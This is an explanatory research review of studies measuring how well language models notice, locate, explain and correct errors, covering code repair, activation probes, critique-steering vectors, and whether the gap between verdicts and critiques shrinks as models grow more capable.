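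The models could answer about 80 percent of the questions without seeing the flawed reasoning, so they didn't need it for most of their right answers. On 200 questions for which GPT-5.2 had misidentified the type of error, it still answered 71.5 percent correctly, compared with 87 percent when it had identified the type. Understanding the error and answering correctly tend to go together, perhaps because both are easier on easy questions, but a model can answer correctly without understanding the error.

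### Repairing code

Software allows a cleaner test, because running a program can show that it fails before anyone has found the bug. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) studied models that read the error message from a failed test, explained what was wrong and wrote a new version of the program. It compared this with writing the same total number of programs from scratch.

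Repairing programs often helped little. On APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 did 5 percent better than with fresh attempts alone when it wrote ten programs and tried to repair each failed one once. It did 3 percent worse when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each. Starting with a varied set of programs helped more than repeatedly trying to repair the same one.

Better explanations made a much larger difference. The researchers took 40 failed programs written by GPT-4 and collected two explanations of each failure from human programmers and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. Of the repairs based on its own explanations, 33.3 percent passed the tests, compared with 52.6 percent of those based on the human ones. In both cases GPT-4 had a second try and knew the program was wrong, so neither advantage can account for the gap.

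This strongly supports the idea that diagnosis held GPT-4 back. On inspection, 32 of its 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. But the human explanations sometimes proposed a different overall approach, so they helped with the fix as well as the diagnosis. GPT-4 also had trouble with the repair itself. On the hardest problems, only 15 percent of its repairs passed even with a human explanation, up from 4 percent with its own.

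Passing the tests doesn't show that a model found the bug, since it may have rewritten the program. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures this by inserting known bugs into working programs and asking for the smallest possible fix. Recall is the share of bugs that the model's edits fix. Precision is the share of its edits that were needed, with a small allowance for extra lines. These are the results for bugs that span several lines, in percent:

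| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8 | 83.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced working programs about equally often, but GPT-5.5 made many more unnecessary changes. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed more than 80 percent of the bugs, and most of their edits were needed. That would be hard to do without locating the bugs, so there is little sign that these two models are much worse at finding bugs than at fixing them on this task.

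Low precision is weak evidence that a model failed to find the bug, because a model can find a bug and still change other code. In a hand-checked sample of successful but imprecise fixes, two thirds of the edits altered code that was already correct, and only 8 percent regenerated the whole solution. When the prompt no longer asked for minimal changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision dropped by 40 points, although its ability to find bugs had presumably not changed. Giving models the tests and error messages helped them fix more programs but did not generally make their edits more precise.

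### Noticing without correcting

In some recent tests, models noticed errors far more often than they corrected them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) gave three older models 500 grade-school math problems each and examined their wrong answers. *mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) used questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on faulty calls to external software, such as requests with a missing or wrong value.

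| Study | Model | Errors noticed (%) | Errors corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Claude 3 Haiku | 10.1 | 29.1 |
| Li | GPT-3.5 | 81.5 | 26.8 |
| Li | DeepSeek-Chat | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Mukherjee and Ghosh | Average of six models | 52.9 | 8.0 |
| Mukherjee and Ghosh | GPT-5 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 78.7 | 80.3 to 86.1 |

These results don't refute Tyen and colleagues, because noticing that an answer is wrong is easier than locating the error. Li also tested whether models notice errors using only wrong answers, so a model that always objected would have scored 100 percent. Given faulty software calls, GPT-4o chose the right tool 86.1 percent of the time and the right values 80.3 percent of the time, but named the type of error only 69.7 percent of the time. A model can write a correct call from the user's request without working out what was wrong with the faulty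 one.

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more of its errors than it detected. It recognized only 15 of its 148 wrong answers as wrong, but corrected 43 of the 148 when asked to check its work. After up to three rounds of checking and solving again, it had corrected 90. Li suggests that some models correct errors by accident when they solve the problem again.

Li also had each model say where its error was and then use that location as a hint. The hints cut the correction rate from 26.8 to 15.5 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1 to 12.8 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek-Chat improved from 5 out of 30 corrections to 8, although Li says in the summary that hints hurt every model. A wrong hint directs the model to a correct step, so the other two may have done worse because they were poor at locating errors. Their results don't show that accurate hints are harmful.

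Errors can also come to light through the correction itself, as with the corrected student solutions in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*.

Mukherjee and Ghosh argue that their models could solve many of the questions they failed to correct. GPT-5's score rose from 83.9 to 86.3 percent when it checked and corrected its answers, but it got at least one of three fresh attempts right 100 percent of the time. However, three attempts only help if somebody knows which one is right. The figures may also come from different questions. One small model was right 10.6 percent of the time on a single attempt, so three attempts should succeed at most 31.8 percent of the time, but the reported figure is 41.2 percent.

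### Errors that models could correct but don't

A model may also fail to correct an error because it never starts looking for one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest cases, the error was as obvious as 1 + 1 = 3. Models often corrected the error in the user's message but left it uncorrected in their own reply.

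Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as 1 minus the success rate on the model's own errors divided by the rate on errors in users' messages. For example, if a model recovers from 80 percent of errors in users' messages but only 28 percent of the same errors in its own replies, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. Across 14 open models that don't write long reasoning before they answer, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. On tasks from Tyen and colleagues' collection, including the swapped objects, it was 62.8 percent.

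Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. The models could therefore correct many of these errors, but "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, and every reply in the test contained an error. Models trained to reason at length may need this prompt less. In two large collections of training examples produced by such models, words like "wait" and "however" appear a median of 30 and 170 times per example, compared with zero in ordinary training collections.

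The effect is much smaller for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had left in their own answers and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The models may have been unable to recognize the rest wherever they appeared.

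## Do models hold information about errors that they do not put into words?

They do, but the information seems to be mostly about whether something is wrong, and much less about what is wrong. Researchers look for it by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from the numbers that a model computes as it works. On simple addition, a probe can recover the correct digit when the model is about to write a wrong one. On long solutions to hard mathematics problems, probes can predict a wrong answer, but they locate the failing step no better than a rule based only on the solution's length. No study described here compares a probe with a written critique, so the evidence that models identify flaws and then leave them out of their critiques is indirect.

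### Luck, cues and unspoken reasons

A model that rejects a flawed answer and gives a bad reason may have guessed. The earlier estimate for pairs of chatbot answers suggests that most such verdicts could be lucky guesses.

The model may instead have relied on a statistical cue, a feature that tends to accompany errors but isn't a reason to reject the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a discriminator that recognizes a labeler's writing style and could reject a summary because that labeler's work often draws criticism. Their synthetic tasks rule out this cue because no labeler writes the answers.

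The remaining possibility is that the model has usable information about the flaw and its critique omits it.

Pairs of texts that differ only in the flaw, like the clinical notes, can help tell these apart. Suppose researchers correct a wrong year in a careless labeler's summary. Over many such pairs, a model that guesses will do no better than chance, and one that relies on the labeler's style will reject both versions. Only a model that responds to the year will consistently reject the flawed version and accept the corrected one.

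Even that model might have registered the sentence as odd without encoding the correct year. To show that it held more information than it put in its critique, researchers would need to recover a specific detail from it that the critique left out, such as the faulty sentence or the correct year.

### How a probe works

A language model passes each word, or part of a word, through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Researchers train a probe on these numbers in four steps:

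1. They collect examples with known labels, such as sums that the model gets right and sums that it gets wrong.
2. They run the model on each example and record the activations at a chosen layer and position.
3. They train the probe to predict the label from the activations, and leave the model itself unchanged.
4. They test the probe on examples that it didn't see in training.

The simplest probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

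p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed example gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe can score highly even if the model hasn't noticed an error, because activations also reflect a text's length, format and numbers, and the probe can pick up on those instead.

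Probes that outperform a model's stated verdicts may be picking up a surface feature, such as answer length, rather than hidden knowledge of errors. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) had 50 open-weight models judge pairs of answers from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6 percent of the time, while probes on the same models agreed 84.6 percent of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9 percent of the time.

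When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6 percent. Probes trained on shuffled labels, which should learn nothing, scored 50.7 percent. About half of the original advantage over chance remained, though features the researchers didn't measure may explain part of that remainder.

The probes also had an advantage over the models because they were trained on human labels from the same benchmark. On two benchmarks where length barely predicts which answer people prefer, the probes did about as well as the models' verdicts, or slightly worse, when the researchers averaged those verdicts over both orders of the answers. Some of the gain on LLMBar may therefore come from learning what that benchmark rewards.

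### Recovering the right digit

Arithmetic lets researchers check for specific information. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Google's small Gemma 2 2B model three-digit sums such as 652 + 185 and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. They focused on the hundreds digit, where the model made most of its errors.

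One set of probes predicted the digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct digit. Both were right more than 90 percent of the time in the deeper layers. The model got about half of these sums wrong, so a probe that only recovered the model's answer would have predicted the correct digit only about half the time.

The probe could in principle have done the addition itself, since the activations contain the two numbers being added. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read those numbers at layer 5 of 26. These probes recovered individual digits with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, but the correct sum became readable only in much later layers. If the probe were doing all of the addition, it should have found the sum as soon as the numbers were readable. The researchers concluded that the activations probably hold partial, noisy information about the sum,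 which the probe cleans up and the model does not fully use.

They then built error detectors. One design flags an error when the probe for the model's answer and the probe for the correct answer disagree. Most designs were over 90 percent accurate on a test set where guessing would score 50 percent. The researchers also gave the model word problems restricted to addition and asked it to write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on plain sums were about 85 percent accurate on these steps, so the signal wasn't tied to one format.

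The best detector flagged 200 of the 685 steps in these problems, and 178 of the flagged steps were wrong while 22 were right. The researchers told the model that the flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation. With the most successful messages, the model fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8 percent) and left all 22 right ones unchanged. With more forceful wording, it fixed only 16 and made one right step wrong. The messages didn't include the digit that a probe could recover, and the model rarely found it when told only to look again.

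This is the best evidence here that a model can hold information about what is wrong. In Saunders and colleagues' addition task, a valid critique had to name a wrong digit and its correct value, and the two probes together supply both for the hundreds digit. But Sun and colleagues never asked the model to criticize its sum, and a critique might have included the information they found missing from its answer.

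### Detecting an altered value

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied errors that enter early in a calculation. They wrote arithmetic problems of two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong value, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. Five model versions with 3 to 8 billion parameters then continued the calculation.

Probes distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 on every model, but the models' answers gave almost no sign that anything was wrong. The four models that answered without extended reasoning never hedged. When asked for a confidence score, models gave values at the two extremes, unrelated to whether the answer was right.

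The same probes couldn't predict whether the altered value would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. This estimate is probably imprecise, because the models solved only 13 to 31 percent of the unaltered problems, so there were few right answers that could become wrong.

Goel and colleagues checked whether the probes had memorized particular problems or kinds of error. Keeping all versions of a problem together in either the training or the test data changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Probes trained on four types of error still scored above 0.91 on the fifth.

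Another of their results suggests that much of this performance may not require the model to detect a mistake in the arithmetic. A probe that used activations averaged over the whole text already reached about 0.91 at layer 0, and later layers raised the score above 0.98. Layer 0 represents each word or number separately, before the model has related them to each other, so the average can reflect only which ones appear in the text. If a problem is built from round numbers, an answer that is off by 1 may make the text look unusual.

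The researchers also tried using the probe to trigger repairs. Detection worked for all five types of error, but they say the success of repairs depends on the type. On one model, redoing the step before the alarm fixed seven of 16 problems with a wrong unit and spoiled one. On 11 problems with a wrong percentage, it fixed two and spoiled four. Another method samples several continuations and keeps the one whose activations look least like an error. The researchers had claimed in earlier unpublished work that this method fixes errors without spoiling right answers, but they now say that this also depends on the type of error. Even this narrower claim is tentative, because there were only 9 to 16 problems of each type.

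### Predicting which errors a model can fix

Answers to factual questions contain no written steps to check. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and had it answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. The model approved 98 percent of its right answers, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones.

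The researchers trained probes on the activations at the line break right after the answer. The model computes these activations before it reads the instruction to check its work, so they can't depend on that instruction.

The most interesting test covers 856 wrong answers that the model went on to change. About a third of the new answers were right. The table shows how well different signals predicted which ones:

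| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.524 |
| Several outward signals combined, including stated confidence | 0.475 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.614 |

The probe did better than any of the model's own reports, but 0.614 is a weak signal. Given a successful change and a failed one, the probe would rank them correctly about 61 percent of the time. Other results were stronger, with 0.774 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.862 for Gemma on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

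The probe might have detected only that some questions were easier for the model than others. To control for this, Kumaran and colleagues estimated how likely the model was to know the answer to each question, and the activations still improved the prediction. They concluded that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to correct an error. The probe's prediction of success is useful for deciding when to ask for a second attempt, but it does not show what the right answer is or why the first one was wrong.

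### Signals that a model may not use

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse: that a probe can read some information, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the model used this particular information to reach its verdict. They provide evidence for the first two and leave the third open.

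Kumaran and colleagues tested the second claim by scrambling the model's representation of its own answer, which almost eliminated its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring them at the line break after the answer brought back about 74 percent of the lost ability. Restoring them at some later positions brought back none of it, even though probes could also predict the verdict there, so a probe alone would not have revealed the difference.

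The model can use the information at the line break but doesn't depend on it. Removing that information alone had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carries much the same signal.

The repair results in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* support the same conclusion. When Goel and colleagues had models redo the altered step, the share of altered problems that the probe flagged fell from nearly all to between 32 and 39 percent. The models' accuracy did not rise by a similar amount, so whatever the probe detected was probably not the main cause of the wrong answers.

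### A direction that makes models more critical

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to strengthen the signal. They use "critique" for the ability to detect and correct errors, whether or not the model writes about them.

They first inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of four models that think at length before they answer. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted mistake is 3 + 4 = 6, and the model carries on from there to a total of $20. It then gives the correct total of $18 in its final answer, without mentioning the mistake.

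On grade-school problems, three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently 55 to 77 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B did so 20 percent of the time and more often corrected the error openly.

Phan and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden error detection, but the models may simply have redone the sum. The final answer about the ducks includes 3 + 4 = 7 and calculates the rest from that. The researchers tried to rule this out by hiding the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning, and the larger models still often recovered. However, the faulty reasoning still mentioned the three eggs and the four eggs, so a model could add them again. A test with newly written problems does make it unlikely that the models had memorized the answers.

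Silent recovery was also much rarer when the mistakes were the models' own. When no errors were inserted, the four models reached a wrong conclusion in 4 to 18 percent of the grade-school problems, and they still gave the right answer in only about 5 to 11 percent of those cases.

To extract what they call the critique vector, the researchers took 1,000 training questions and compared two runs of each. In one, the reasoning and the answer were both right. In the other, an inserted error had made the reasoning wrong, but the answer was still right. They averaged the activations over the final answer in each run and subtracted one average from the other:

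v = the mean over all questions of (h with the error − h without it)

Here h is the averaged list of activations at one layer. When the researchers translated v into the words it makes more likely, "wrongly" and "Nope" were near the top for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" were near the top for the largest R1 model.

They then added v to the activations of models that were checking other solutions, or subtracted it. The models had to name the wrong step or report that there was none. One test set was ProcessBench, a collection of solutions to mathematics problems, and the other was the set of puzzle traces that Tyen and colleagues had labelled. The table shows the percentage of solutions judged correctly:

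| Model | ProcessBench: subtracted | Unchanged | Added | Puzzle traces: subtracted | Unchanged | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 78.7 | 81.2 | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.9 |
| R1 8B | 39.0 | 40.5 | 43.0 | 20.5 | 25.6 | 32.9 |
| R1 14B | 70.5 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 51.7 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| R1 32B | 73.0 | 75.7 | 77.9 | 52.1 | 54.9 | 57.3 |

The changes were small but consistent in direction. They were larger on problems with inserted errors, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77 percent to nearly 90 percent when the researchers added v and fell to just over 50 percent when they subtracted it. Adding v sometimes made the model reject sound solutions, but the gains outweighed these losses. Using the model's representation of the word "wrong" in place of v had no consistent effect.

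The vector may partly reflect the presence of faulty reasoning rather than the model's response to it. A probe trained on the same two kinds of run recognized nearly all the recoveries, but it also classed 64 to 68 percent of failed recoveries as successes. Ordinary runs are a better baseline for that figure than the 50 percent chance rate the researchers use. The probe almost never confused ordinary runs with recoveries, so the failures look much more like recoveries than ordinary runs do. A second probe separated successes from failures quite well, but it used activations from the final answer, where a successful model is already writing out the corrected sum.

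Since the researchers add the same v to every problem, it can't contain information about the flaw in any one of them. It seems to make the model more likely to doubt what it reads, much as adding the word "Wait" did in Tsui's experiments. The model still has to find the error in the text. The gains are therefore good evidence that models check less thoroughly than they could, but only weak evidence that they had already found the errors they failed to report.

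### Knowing that a solution fails, and knowing where

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested directly whether activations show where a solution fails. They used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. To find where a solution failed, they had the model continue it from many points, up to 16 times from each. They defined the failing step as the first one after which the success rate stays at or below 10 percent.

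A probe predicted whether the final answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only 11 features of the written solution, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 or 0.78. Most of what the probe could predict was therefore also predictable from the text.

Finding the failing step was harder. Failures tend to come about 70 to 75 percent of the way through a solution, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the length. They trained a probe on the smaller model's activations to pick out the failing step and tested it on 2,289 solutions, but it didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging the predictions of five such probes beat the rule in one of two training set-ups, so the activations probably contain a little information about where the failure is.

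A better probe might find more. Subhnil and colleagues think the main obstacle was noise in their labels, which rest on a small number of continuations. They also found that in about half of the solutions, the activations recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. The failing step also isn't always the first false statement, because a model can often recover from a mistake. Even so, a signal that could predict a wrong answer barely helped to find the step that caused it.

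The six studies compare activations with different kinds of output:

| Study | What the activations helped to predict or change | What the researchers compared them with |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The correct digit, and whether the model's digit is wrong | The model's own sum |
| Goel and colleagues | Whether an earlier value had been altered | Stated confidence, hedging, and the model's uncertainty about its next word |
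| Kumaran and colleagues | The model's verdict, and whether its second answer is right | Stated confidence, yes-or-no verdicts, and the probability of the answer |
| Phan and colleagues | Recovery from an inserted error | The conclusion of the written reasoning |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | Which answer people prefer | The model's verdict |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Whether the answer is wrong, and the failing step | Features of the text, and its length |

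Only two of these studies use confidence reports, and none uses written critiques. Phan and colleagues come closest, because they look for corrections in the reasoning and ask models to name wrong steps. But confidence scores and critiques give different information. A model that reports high confidence in a wrong answer might still name the flaw if asked to find one.

A direct test would start with answers whose flaws are known. Researchers would ask a model for a verdict on each answer and several critiques of it, then keep the cases where the verdict is right but every critique misses the flaw. They would then check whether a probe trained on other problems can identify the flaw in those cases, and do so better than a classifier that sees only the text. Success would show that the model held specific information about the flaw that its critiques left out. Getting a model to report such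 information is the problem alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

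## Does the gap close as models become more capable?

The gap does not reliably close as models become more capable. Stronger models generally give better verdicts and write better critiques, but the two don't always improve at the same rate. In OpenAI's 2022 study, self-critiques of summaries became more helpful as models improved, yet the CD gap stayed about the same. More recent results are mixed. When models judge chatbot answers, some stronger ones give much better reasons even though their verdicts are no more accurate. In proof checking, the models that reject the most flawed proofs tend to give weaker reasons for each rejection.

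Critiques and verdicts can both improve without the gap between them shrinking. If one model identifies 30 percent of flaws in its critiques and detects 50 percent in its verdicts, and a more capable model identifies 50 percent and detects 70 percent, the gap is still 20 points.

### Why a better critic can fall behind

A more capable model also writes better answers. The mistakes it still makes tend to be subtler, so a critic that has to judge its own model's work gets a harder job as it improves. The numbers in this example are invented:

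| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its flaws that are obvious | 75% | 20% |
| Obvious flaws caught by verdict / named by critique | 90% / 80% | 98% / 95% |
| Subtle flaws caught by verdict / named by critique | 40% / 20% | 60% / 40% |
| All its flaws caught by verdict / named by critique | 77.5% / 65% | 67.6% / 51% |
| Gap over all its flaws | 12.5 points | 16.6 points |

The strong model is better than the weak one at both detecting and explaining flaws, whether the flaws are obvious or subtle. Its gap between the two tasks is smaller for obvious flaws and no larger for subtle ones. The overall gap still grows because most of the strong model's flaws are subtle, and its critiques name a smaller share of all its flaws than the weak model's critiques did of its own.

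Users may still be better off with the strong model, because fewer of its answers are flawed. If 80 percent of the weak model's answers are flawed and 40 percent of the strong model's are, the share of all answers with a flaw that the critique misses falls from 28 percent to about 20 percent. But a user who receives a flawed answer from the strong model is less likely to learn what is wrong with it.

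What a comparison measures therefore depends on whose answers the models judge. Having every model judge the same answers shows which is the better critic, while having each model judge its own answers shows whether models can still critique their own mistakes as they become more capable.

### The 2022 models

Saunders and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. They ranked their five models by loss on the fine-tuning tasks, which measures how badly a model predicts what labelers wrote in examples held back from training. They couldn't rank them by size alone because the models had learned from different collections of text before fine-tuning.

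For each word or part of a word, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the labeler wrote. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The model's score is its average loss over all the text, and lower is better. Among models whose sizes could be compared, lower loss correlated closely with having more parameters, so the researchers call models with lower loss "larger".

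This is a sensible way to rank mismatched models, but it isn't independent of the results. The held-out text includes critiques, so a model counts as "larger" partly because it is better at predicting labelers' critiques. We should therefore expect labelers to find its critiques more helpful.

On this summarization task, larger models wrote helpful critiques for a greater share of their own flawed summaries. This happened even though better models' summaries were harder to criticize, including when only summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw were counted. The models' ability to critique therefore improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticize.

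Saunders and colleagues were cautious about extending the trend. Their training data contained more critiques of answers from strong models than from weak ones, though they thought this made little difference. They saw similar but less clear trends on the synthetic tasks and had no strong reason to think the improvement was fundamental. They didn't know whether it would persist if models were trained with reinforcement learning both to answer and to critique.

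Verdicts improved about as much as critiques did, so the CD gap for summaries was roughly constant across the five models. Those results come from choosing between two answers. With more answers to choose from, the benefit of selecting by verdicts seemed to grow slightly with model size, while the benefit of selecting by critiques did not. The data were noisy, but they don't suggest that the gap was about to close.

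The CD gap may have decreased with scale on most of the synthetic tasks. A decrease would mean that critiques were catching up with verdicts on 3-SAT, where verdicts did better, but moving further ahead on a task like addition, where critiques already did better.

On RACE, the reading test, the CD gap increased instead. Critiques were already close to the oracle's performance and had little room to improve, so the increase probably came from verdicts catching up. That would fit the researchers' expectation that an outside check on critiques matters less for very capable models. An increase in the CD gap therefore doesn't always indicate a problem with critiques.

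The larger models could also improve their summaries by revising them, while the smaller models gained little or nothing from revision. When the researchers forced every model to act on a critique, the smallest did especially badly. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful.

### Judging compared with answering

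Two other early studies often come up in discussions of scale, but neither measures the CD gap. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could tell right answers from wrong ones. The models wrote an analysis before each verdict, but the researchers scored only the verdict, assuming that a right verdict usually follows from a sound analysis.

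In one problem, Heather buys two four-packs of razors at $4 each, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. The answer under review includes the price of both packs and gets 75 cents per razor. PaLM 2's analysis points out that the second pack is free, which makes the price 25 cents. A model that wrote "incorrect" after blaming the error on the coupon would have earned the same score.

On math problems and factual questions, the medium-sized and smaller models did about as well as random guessing. Among the models not further trained to follow instructions, only the largest version of PaLM 2 did clearly better. On computer code, even that model was right just 54 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues took this as evidence that critique ability emerges only in large models. But they had picked convincing wrong answers and questions of medium difficulty, so the small models might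 have caught cruder mistakes.

When the PaLM 2 models judged their own answers, the larger ones did better on math but not on the factual questions, which target common misconceptions. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned a falsehood will both give it as an answer and judge it correct, whereas it can catch an arithmetic error by checking again.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measures how much a model's answers improve when the model filters or reweights them by its own verdicts. This corresponds to D minus G in the 2022 study and involves no critiques. As training compute increased, the improvement showed no clear trend in absolute terms but grew relative to the room for improvement.

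A smaller gain in percentage points can remove a larger share of the errors. A rise from 50 to 60 percent accuracy removes a fifth of the errors, while a rise from 90 to 95 percent removes half of them.

The same study found that a fixed verifier brings smaller gains as the generator gets stronger, as one would expect if better answers are harder to fault. A checker that is too weak for its generator can still give accurate verdicts. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a critic to tell real reasoning traces from generated ones. The first critic was smaller than the generator, and within a few hundred training steps it had learned shortcuts. It still scored well on examples it hadn't seen, but its verdicts gave the generator nothing to learn from. This is only an analogy, because the critic's task wasn't to find flaws.

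For simple facts, the gap between judging and answering usually closes with more training. *The Future of Facts* covers eight open models trained on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. With more training, most could do both. Larger models generally learned to do both faster, although one small model kept a gap throughout.

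GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real facts. They tended to do both tasks well for widely covered recent events, such as closing values of the S&P 500 stock index. The gap did not fully close for any year of winning lottery numbers, which few people write about for long.

Part of the CD gap for factual errors may arise because a useful critique often supplies the right fact, which the model has to recall, while a verdict only requires it to recognize that something is wrong. A partly trained model could reject a false claim about a disease's cure without being able to name the real one. More exposure to the fact should fix that, but it wouldn't necessarily help the model critique a flawed argument, where there may be no single fact to recall.

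More training doesn't always improve verdicts. When researchers replaced an old fact with a new one in the training text, models gave the new answer but still approved the old one.

### Better reasons at the same accuracy

Binghai Wang and colleagues recently compared models on the same pairs of chatbot answers. OpenAI's o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but gave much weaker reasons. Similarly, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but recovered substantially fewer of the experts' reasons.

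Among the leading models, too, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro had higher rationale consistency than GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, even where accuracy was similar. Accuracy may no longer distinguish these models because it has little room left to rise. Some pairs are easy, and on others the experts' choice may be close to a matter of taste. Recovering specific reasons is much harder, so rationale consistency still distinguishes the models.

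In these comparisons, the stronger models have the smaller gap, in the loose sense that they give better reasons for the same verdicts. This doesn't show that weak models generally reach good verdicts for bad reasons, because accuracy and rationale consistency mostly rose together across all 19 models, and o3-mini was an outlier in all four subject areas. Size may not be why o3-mini's reasons were worse than o3's, since the two are different products.

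The ranking of the models also depends somewhat on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved into first place on the creative-writing examples, but the ranking was otherwise similar.

### More rejections with weaker reasons

Proof checking seems to show the opposite pattern. A model's average mark for a rejection is its VerifierBench score with reasons divided by the share of flawed proofs it rejected. That mark would be 50 percent if all the model's reasons were poor, and 75 percent if it always identified the main flaw but its reasons were otherwise imperfect.

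The table also shows how many of the flawed proofs each model could have rejected for the main flaw, given its scores. Kong and colleagues report the first three columns of figures. The last two are approximate calculations from their averages.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Score with reasons | Average mark per rejection | Rejected for the main flaw (%) |
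|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 75% | 37 to 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 78% | 37 to 65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 79% | 41 to 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 80% | 29 to 49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 83% | 25 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 92% | 32 to 38 |

Of these six models, GPT-5.5-xhigh was the best at writing proofs and gpt-oss-120b was by far the worst. Yet gpt-oss-120b earned a higher average mark than GPT-5.5-xhigh for the reasons it gave when rejecting proofs. It was also the meta-verifier, so it graded its own reasons, which may have helped it a little.

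A model's average mark is more closely related to how readily it rejects proofs than to how good it is at mathematics. Across all eleven models in the study, the rank correlation between the share of flawed proofs rejected and the average mark is about −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The correlation between proof-writing ability and the average mark is about −0.24, which is too weak to support a conclusion with only eleven models.

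A checker that rejects a proof only when the flaw is plain can usually explain its decision. A stricter checker also rejects proofs with subtler flaws, where it is more likely to give a poor reason. Those extra rejections lower the average quality of its explanations, even if it explains the plain flaws just as well.

The last column shows why a high average can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro must have identified the main flaw in at least 41 percent of the flawed proofs, which is more than Claude Opus 4.8 or gpt-oss-120b could have identified even if every one of their rejections had a good reason. DeepSeek's critiques would be better for someone who wants to find as many real flaws as possible, although they would have to sort through more bad ones.

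The measured gap widened between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5-xhigh, a newer model in the same family. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 8.3 points more of the flawed proofs, but its score when reasons also counted rose by only 4.3 points, so the difference between the two scores grew from 14.2 to 18.2 points. It also rejected far fewer valid proofs, so its extra rejections are unlikely to be luck. It may have found more of the main flaws while also adding complaints that the reviewers didn't share, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

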